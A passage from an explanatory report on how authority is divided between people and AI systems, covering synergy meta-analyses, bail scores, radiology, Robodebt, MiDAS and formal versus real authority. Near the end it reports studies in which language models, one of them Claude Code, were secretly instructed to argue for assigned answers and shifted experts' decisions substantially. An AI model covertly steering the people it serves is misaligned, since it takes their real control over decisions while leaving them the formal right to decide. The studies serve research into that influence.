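Results differed most between experiments in which the person did better than the AI when each worked alone and those in which the AI did better. Even when the AI was better, people gained a lot from its advice (augmentation of 0.74). They moved towards the AI's answers but stopped short of them, so the result looks like a success when compared with the person working alone but a failure when compared with the AI alone.

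Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy. Synergy also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7 per cent of the variation came from something other than sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any one bank.

### Why it matters who is better alone

To explain the split, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*:

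| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review genuine? | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Which bird is this? | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Only the disagreements matter here. Let H be the share of cases that only the person would get right, and M the share that only the machine would. Let s be the chance that she keeps her own answer when she is right, and r the chance that she keeps it when the machine is right. Together they beat the machine alone if

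s × H > r × M.

If the person's and the machine's errors were unrelated, only the person would be right on about 15 per cent of the hotel reviews (H), and only the machine on about 33 per cent (M). To beat the machine, people would have had to keep their right answers more than 2.2 times as readily as their wrong ones. The joint score of 69 per cent would mean they settled about six in ten disagreements correctly, whereas they would have got nearly seven in ten right by always siding with the AI. On the birds, they would have settled more than eight in ten correctly, compared with about six in ten if they had always trusted themselves.

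The required ratio rises quickly as the machine improves. If an officer is right 70 per cent of the time and her software is right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to be eight times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

The original experiment complicates the explanation. Cabrera and colleagues used a simulated AI that was right on 22 of every 30 cases, told participants it was 90 per cent accurate, and assigned only about 25 people to each version of each task. Seeing the AI's answers alone didn't significantly change overall accuracy in any task. The significant gains came in groups that also saw notes on where the AI tended to fail, and the joint scores of 69 and 90 per cent appear to come from those groups. On two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, but adding the notes eliminated that loss.

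On the hotel reviews, the notes helped people follow the AI on ordinary reviews but did not help them with the reviews that the notes covered. This is surprising because, according to one note, the AI was right only 20 per cent of the time about one type of review, and with two possible answers, people could have chosen the opposite. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer wherever a note put its accuracy below half would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent, without being able to recognise a fake. Poor skill at the task therefore cannot be the whole reason people fell short of the machine.

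A third task, labelling satellite images, fits the explanation less well. People alone scored around 90 per cent, far above the AI, yet having the AI made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Synergy may still be more likely when people outperform the AI on their own.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiments more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Participants received such *outcome feedback* in only ten papers. Without it, they would struggle to work out when to overrule the AI, as would a loan officer who never learned which borrowers repaid.

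When the AI explained its answers, experiments without feedback averaged a synergy of −0.31, and those with feedback averaged 0.30. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. When the AI gave no explanations, experiments with feedback showed no detectable improvement over those without it.

The negative figure is fairly secure. It is based on 148 effects, and its 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) runs from −0.48 to −0.11. The positive figure is based on 24 effects, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average might be zero or slightly negative. The estimated difference between the two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

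Even a precise difference would not prove that feedback caused it, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also pick clearer tasks or recruit keener participants. The result kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other recorded features in turn, but ten papers can't rule out unrecorded differences.

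Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether participants received feedback. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants received feedback after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent.

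Feedback can therefore teach people to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But an adviser that is always wrong is much easier to detect than software that is wrong in one case out of twenty. Jones and colleagues measured whether people followed the model, not whether the person and model together outperformed the model alone. The bank's officers also rarely get feedback so promptly.

### Have language models changed the pattern?

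Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older ones that could only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

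Better AI has not removed the average loss. It is less clear whether the loss has grown, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ. The agents may also have misread some papers. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. A bigger weakness is that only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it, so a bank can't learn from most of this literature whether its officers would improve on the software.

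Several recent experiments suggest why the loss persists. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on hard questions about facts, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of questions, and people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78 per cent. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3 per cent, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

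Xu and colleagues then gave people the last word on the questions where the AI was least sure. People alone got 28.4 per cent of these right, the AI alone 37.7 per cent, and people who saw the AI's two most likely answers 38.3 per cent. This is technically synergy, but on a test of 122 questions the lead over the AI is less than one question. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not improve significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

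Advice can reduce the number of errors that people catch. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of reviewers answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 61.7 per cent with a list of the model's candidate answers. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions that the model got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on those the model got right. The comparison is observational, so something other than the advice may have contributed.

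Medicine offers less evidence. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians alone averaged 28.97 on five cases, the AI alone 33.80, and the two together 33.62. The pair therefore scored much higher than physicians alone, but no higher than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In those that also tested the AI alone, the pair did not consistently outperform it.

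### Two exceptions

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

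Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. Conversation might explain the difference, because a good question can change what the AI produces. The loan officer could tell the software about the supermarket opening across the road and get a new estimate, instead of having to choose between its old one and her own.

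However, the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation. Jones and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because conversations persuaded people much more than bare hints did, and the model could be just as persuasive when it was wrong.

The other exception is one of the few experiments to vary who decides. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom manage a shop's stock in a simulation. A standard formula suggested how much to order, and in some versions a language model read the suggestion and gave its own. The scores are profits on a common scale:

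| Who decides the order | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| The AI, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| A person, after seeing the AI's suggestion and reasoning | 0.534 |
| The AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Giving people the last word helped in this experiment. They stepped in when the AI missed something, such as the loss of an order. They also saw the demand after every order, and most of the earlier experiments lacked such prompt feedback.

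The last two rows involve the same AI and the same people, but they differ in more than who had the right to decide. People who decided also looked at the stock in every period, while people who guided the AI did so in only one period in four. Some of the difference may come from the deciders paying attention more often. Baek and colleagues also never tested people without the formula, so they showed that people with the AI beat both the AI alone and people with the formula. That is slightly less than synergy in the strict sense.

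### Do other divisions of authority do better?

If people often misuse the last word, a fixed rule might combine human and AI judgements better than they do. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well documented to produce better results than either alone. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested forecasts of how new ventures would perform, found that no combination of a human and a language model beat the best model alone.

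Person and machine could also do different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the parts in advance, and their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better synergy in experiments with some division of labour. They treat this as a hypothesis to test further, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and those experiments may differ from the others in other ways. A bank could try dividing the work by having the software estimate the default risk while the officer judges only what the accounts leave out.

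### From average accuracy to the decision right

When a machine has proved more accurate than the people who would overrule it, the average results suggest that giving those people the last word will lower accuracy. A bank in that position shouldn't assume that its officers make decisions safer. It needs evidence that they are much more likely to overrule the machine when their own answer is right than when it is wrong.

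The averages are a weaker argument for handing the decision to the machine. Experimenters can tell who was better because they know the right answers, but the bank has to judge that before its loans have succeeded or failed. Results also may not carry over to new questions of the same kind. In the older advice experiment, people with AI had beaten both people alone and the AI alone on a set of law-school admission questions, but Riedl and Weidmann found that this no longer held once they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool.

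Many experiments also give the person and the machine the same material. Cabrera and colleagues' participants saw the same review or photograph that the AI had supposedly judged, whereas an officer may have visited the bakery. Such experiments have high overlap in Amin and colleagues' model, which leaves the person little to add.

Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Suppose that over 1,000 applications an officer wrongly overturns six correct recommendations, each costing the bank $1,000, and stops one fraudulent loan of $40,000 that the software would have approved. She makes five more errors than the software but saves the bank $34,000. An experiment that counted only correct answers would record this as negative synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth having for this reason even when the AI is more accurate on average. Researchers need to test separately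 whether people catch the dangerous errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewers correctly judged 89.7 per cent of a set of unsafe plans without help and 81.2 per cent when they had the model's list of answers.

If a law or the bank's own policy requires a person to decide, the bank can't use the software alone, so augmentation becomes the relevant measure. Speed may count too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases, some with an AI that backed each recommendation with quotations from the case file. The students with the AI were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. Both of the large reviews also support giving the officer the software. The true gain may be smaller than their averages, because the less precise experiments in both reviews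 tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

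## What happened when courts, hospitals and public agencies divided authority differently?

Real systems are harder to judge than laboratory experiments because a court that detains someone before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released, just as the bank never learns whether the bakery would have repaid a loan it refused. Researchers and auditors have closely examined systems that use each of the three main modes of decision or a mixture of them.

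| System | Mode | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail scores in American courts | AI-assisted | Scores a defendant's risk and recommends an outcome | A judge decides |
| Chest X-ray experiment | AI-assisted | Estimates the probability of disease | A radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| Breast screening in Sweden | Routing, with AI assistance | Scores each scan and marks suspicious areas | One or two radiologists read the scan, depending on the score |
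| Robodebt in Australia | Automated | Calculates welfare debts from tax records | Recipients have to disprove the debt |
| MiDAS in Michigan | Automated until August 2015 | Finds that claimants have committed fraud | Claimants can appeal |

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The *selective-labels problem* arises when a decision determines whether its outcome can be observed, so the records show outcomes for only some cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem at a company that wanted to compare an AI with its loan officers. When an officer had approved someone the AI would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid, but applicants whom officers had refused had no loan to repay. The company could therefore see which bad loans the AI would have prevented, but not whether it would have approved good borrowers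 whom the officers had refused.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Suppose the bank shows its officers the software's recommendation for 1,000 applications, picked at random, and hides it for another 1,000:

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Recommendation shown | 650 | 62 | 588 |

Because the bank split the applications at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. Officers who saw the recommendation lent to 48 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused 48 fewer. They also made two more bad loans, so the recommendation prevented 46 errors on balance, even though nobody knows how many people were wrongly refused in either group.

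Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this reasoning works in general. They also show that the same trial can only set limits on how well the software would do alone. If the software would approve 100 applicants whom the officers refused, those applicants might all default or all repay, so on those cases it could make anywhere from 100 more errors than the officers to 100 fewer.

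### Judges who override a bail score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and whether they must first deposit money (*cash bail*). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override its recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

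A judge may override the software only because she is more lenient than its designers, and her leniency is not a measure of how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 83 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested. She had detained some of those 83, so their outcomes were missing. But the court assigned judges by shift, more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each score, they plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct of the people released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how everyone with that score or a lower one would have behaved.

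By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software. About 69 per cent did worse than random choice would have, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The judges chose so poorly that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. The number who committed misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to nearly 15 of every 100 people arrested, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants.

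The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar defendants, so they did not succeed by overriding it less. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise), so the differences weren't just luck.

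The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best tenth and let only them override the software. Years of experience did not predict which judges were in that group, and former police officers were less likely to be in it.

These results depend heavily on the extended line. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, because every detained defendant might have behaved well or every one might have behaved badly. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about the remaining defendants. It still puts the share at 87 per cent or more. The results also assume that the judges cared only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society hardly changed the result.

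### Why a randomised trial reached a different answer

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges made better bail decisions than the software would have made alone. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the score into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, for which it was randomly decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had, but seeing it did not reduce errors. The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

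Angelova and colleagues moved the software's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well the software ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the cut-off. In Dane County, the software recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge, without seeing the score, demanded it in 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, so whoever demanded cash less often was likely to look more accurate on that measure. Software can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict. The two places also used different software, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference between the studies' results.

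A second randomised trial, in Utah, shows how much the cut-off can vary. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases, in some of which judges saw the same Public Safety Assessment, with Utah's own formula. This time the judges were harsher than the software. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges demanded cash anyway in about 80 per cent of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72 per cent if they had. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the more the results favour showing judges the score.

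An average effect can also hide differences between groups. The first analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but some evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

Judges may also use a recommendation to protect themselves. If a released defendant commits a crime, voters may blame the judge, but nobody can identify a particular person she detained needlessly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Recommendations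 to be lenient can also influence judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that they made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because she can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

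Medical researchers can avoid the selective-labels problem by asking several experts to judge every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose old chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored each diagnosis against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

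The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did use the estimates, which narrowed the gap between their own estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. The AI's estimates improved diagnoses when it was confident that a disease was absent and made them worse when it was unsure. They also made diagnoses worse when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong, a judgment that was correct more often than not.

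Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model, observed here in professionals doing a version of their normal work. Giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only have wasted some of its information, but neglecting the overlap can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

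The clinical history, which the AI never saw, improved diagnoses by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until radiologists learn to combine the two better, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's output.

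The specialists' average opinion can be wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But the radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. Greater skill may not protect people either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion.

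### Mammograms with one reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each screening mammogram. Traditionally, two radiologists read every scan, and radiologists are in short supply. Lund University explains that the AI based this decision on a risk score and also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show what would happen if the AI cleared some scans alone.

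In early results, radiologists with AI support had 44 per cent less reading to do and found 29 per cent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening can detect some that would never have harmed the patient. The number of *interval cancers* is a better test. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues define these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) as cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

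HealthDay (2026) reports that among 105,934 women, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The difference, which ecancer describes as a 12 per cent reduction, amounts to roughly 82 women with AI and 93 without it, and could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, and it did. There is firmer evidence that the method found more of the cancers present. According to epocrates, standard reading caught 73.8 per cent of them and the AI-supported method caught significantly more, while both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

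MASAI's success is consistent with the X-ray experiment. The Swedish hospitals saved work by removing the second reader from low-risk scans, and kept that reader for scans where a second opinion was most likely to matter. Radiologists could still contribute even if they were imperfect at combining the AI's opinion with their own. But because the hospitals introduced the risk-based routing and the AI's marks together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

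A two-year trial also provides little evidence about what happens to doctors who use AI for much longer, or who have to work without it again. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. They may have lost some skill or got used to waiting for the highlight. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also have contributed. If the AI caused the decline, doctors who have to take over when the software fails will be less effective than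 their hospital expects.

### Robodebt: a debt calculated from an average

Australia pays unemployment and other benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. Information Age explains that software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26, compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt if the two differed.

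Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job, claims benefits and truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. His income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The average is correct, but the software uses it as his actual income for every fortnight. It therefore treats $1,000 as undeclared in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work, and bills him for benefits to which he was entitled.

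Human judgement was missing mainly from the analysis. Nobody had to find out what the man had earned in a particular fortnight before the government demanded money from him. He had to prove it himself. Recipients often had to do this years later, because the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11. A lawyer told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that the system had in effect shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipients.

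People higher up still had the authority to stop the scheme. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept using averages as the only basis for debts until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases during that time. Each ruling could free one person from a debt, but the software kept producing more.

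By the end, the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected over $750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. People had taken out loans or emptied their retirement savings to pay. The official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that people had been "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

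### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency used software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and a state review of some of them concluded that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. Government Technology reports that the agency admitted to falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup.

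The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part. It had so far checked 14,454 and reversed 47.5 per cent of those (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Human involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, though these cases may also have been easier.

The main reason, in 72 per cent of the reversals, was almost the same mistake as in Robodebt. The agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they had claimed benefits. It reversed such findings whenever it couldn't get a weekly breakdown from the employer, so some of these people may have broken the rules. But the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence of what they had earned in those weeks.

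Having a human in the loop was not enough in Michigan, which complicates a common reading of Robodebt. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." But an employee who compares an averaged wage with a reported one will repeat the software's mistake, however careful she is. To catch it, she would need the weekly wages and the time to ask an employer for them.

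Errors came to light mostly because the accused complained, and complaining was hard. Only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the state auditor found that the unemployment agency had often failed to notify people properly, so they missed the deadline to appeal. Those who did appeal faced a backlog that reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An advocate told FOX 17 (2016) that people took time off work and travelled to hearings in person, and their cases were dismissed when they arrived.

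Some of the accused faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Refunds to people accused in the first months came nearly four years late.

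### What differed besides the mode

These systems differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of any result is due to how authority was divided. The two worst failures involved automated decisions, but both rested on a calculation that would have misled a person too. AI-assisted decisions ranged from worse than the software's own in the mid-Atlantic city to better in Wisconsin. Several other differences between the systems are at least as informative as the division of authority.

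One difference is whether anyone measured accuracy against the existing practice. The Swedish researchers compared the new method with standard reading on tens of thousands of women and counted the cancers each method missed. The Australian and Michigan agencies could have obtained the actual fortnightly or weekly wages of a few hundred people and checked how often averaging gave the right answer. Employers are slow to provide such records, but this would have taken far less work than reviewing tens of thousands of accusations afterwards.

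The systems also differed in which mistakes they revealed. Missed cancers usually show up within a few years, whether a person or an AI missed them. A bail judge hears about the people she wrongly released but not those she wrongly detained. The welfare agencies had a similar selective-labels problem, because someone who pays a false debt without arguing looks the same in the records as someone who owed the money. The agencies could easily see only the errors that people appealed, so when poor notices and long queues reduced the number of appeals, they also made the software look more accurate.

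Appeals in both places did provide a warning. When only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings are upheld, something is probably wrong, even if innocent people are more likely to appeal. But a tribunal that can correct only individual cases cannot change the rule behind them. The inquiry into Robodebt recommended a clear way for anyone affected by an automated decision to seek review. To prevent another Robodebt, someone who can change the software would also have to learn the results of those reviews and act on them.

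The most important difference may be who paid for the errors. In the earlier model of checking, a person checks a recommendation when the loss from an undetected error is large enough. But a welfare agency that counts every debt it raises as money saved has a reason not to check, because a false debt looks like a gain until someone successfully challenges it. The people who lost money were among those least able to afford a lawyer or a day off work. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the scheme's projected savings as unreal and counts the costs of running it, investigating it, settling with its victims and cancelling the debts. The government did pay those costs, but years after officials had decided that the checks weren't worth paying for.

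## When does a person who approves stop being the one who decides?

A bail judge can reject the software's recommendation, and a loan officer who has to sign every refusal can withhold her signature, but having that right doesn't mean they control the outcome. In the 1990s, economists developed a theory of this gap between the right to decide and actual control. The theory was about human bosses and subordinates, but much of it also applies to a person who approves a machine's recommendations.

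### A superior who knows less than her subordinate

Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board. But the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

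In their model, which Athey and colleagues later adapted to AI, a superior and a subordinate may each find out what the available projects are worth, and the subordinate then proposes his favourite. If the superior has found out too, she picks her own, whatever he proposed. If she hasn't, rejecting his proposal would mean risking a terrible project or doing nothing, so she does best to accept it as long as their interests overlap. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him. If she is informed with probability s and he with probability a, his proposal settles the matter in this share of cases:

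(1 − s) × a

Suppose the loan officer is the superior, the software is the subordinate, and the software has an acceptable answer for 90 per cent of applications. If she has time to form her own view of half the applications, the software settles 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of them. If her workload grows until she can do this for only one in five, the software settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, even though the bank hasn't changed who has the right to decide.

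Aghion and Tirole list several things that give a subordinate real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent deadlines and having more than one superior. They also observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they get involved only when it arrives, because it is then too late to investigate. A loan officer who first hears of the bakery when "refuse" appears on her screen is in a similar position.

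The theory fits software less well in one respect. Human subordinates work harder at finding good proposals when they expect their superior to accept them, so a superior who loses control gets better proposals in return. This incentive has no effect on software, so the bank may save the officer's time by letting her stop looking, but it won't get better recommendations.

Software can also supply most of what the superior knows. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a credit officer who approves a decision after an AI has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior either knows what the projects are worth or knows that she doesn't. But an officer who carefully reads the software's summary may think she is informed when she has learned only what the software selected.

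*The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) gives an example from a workshop on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. One answer had outdated sources, and the participants checked that the sources were there but not whether they were up to date.

### An agent with a hidden leaning

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how far an AI can influence decisions that formally belong to someone else. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, on a report for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board had to either offer the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3 to 4 per cent, but hadn't defined productivity.

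The analysts were well qualified. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), all of them had passed a test on causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another), and 90 per cent rated themselves proficient or expert. Each had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
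|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Offer the service to all | End it |

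Both options were defensible each time, but an analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was not to falsify data and had to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

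On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, because a coin had picked the option. On average, then, about 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four such quantities in a public analysis plan:

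| What the agent's leaning might affect | Effect (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
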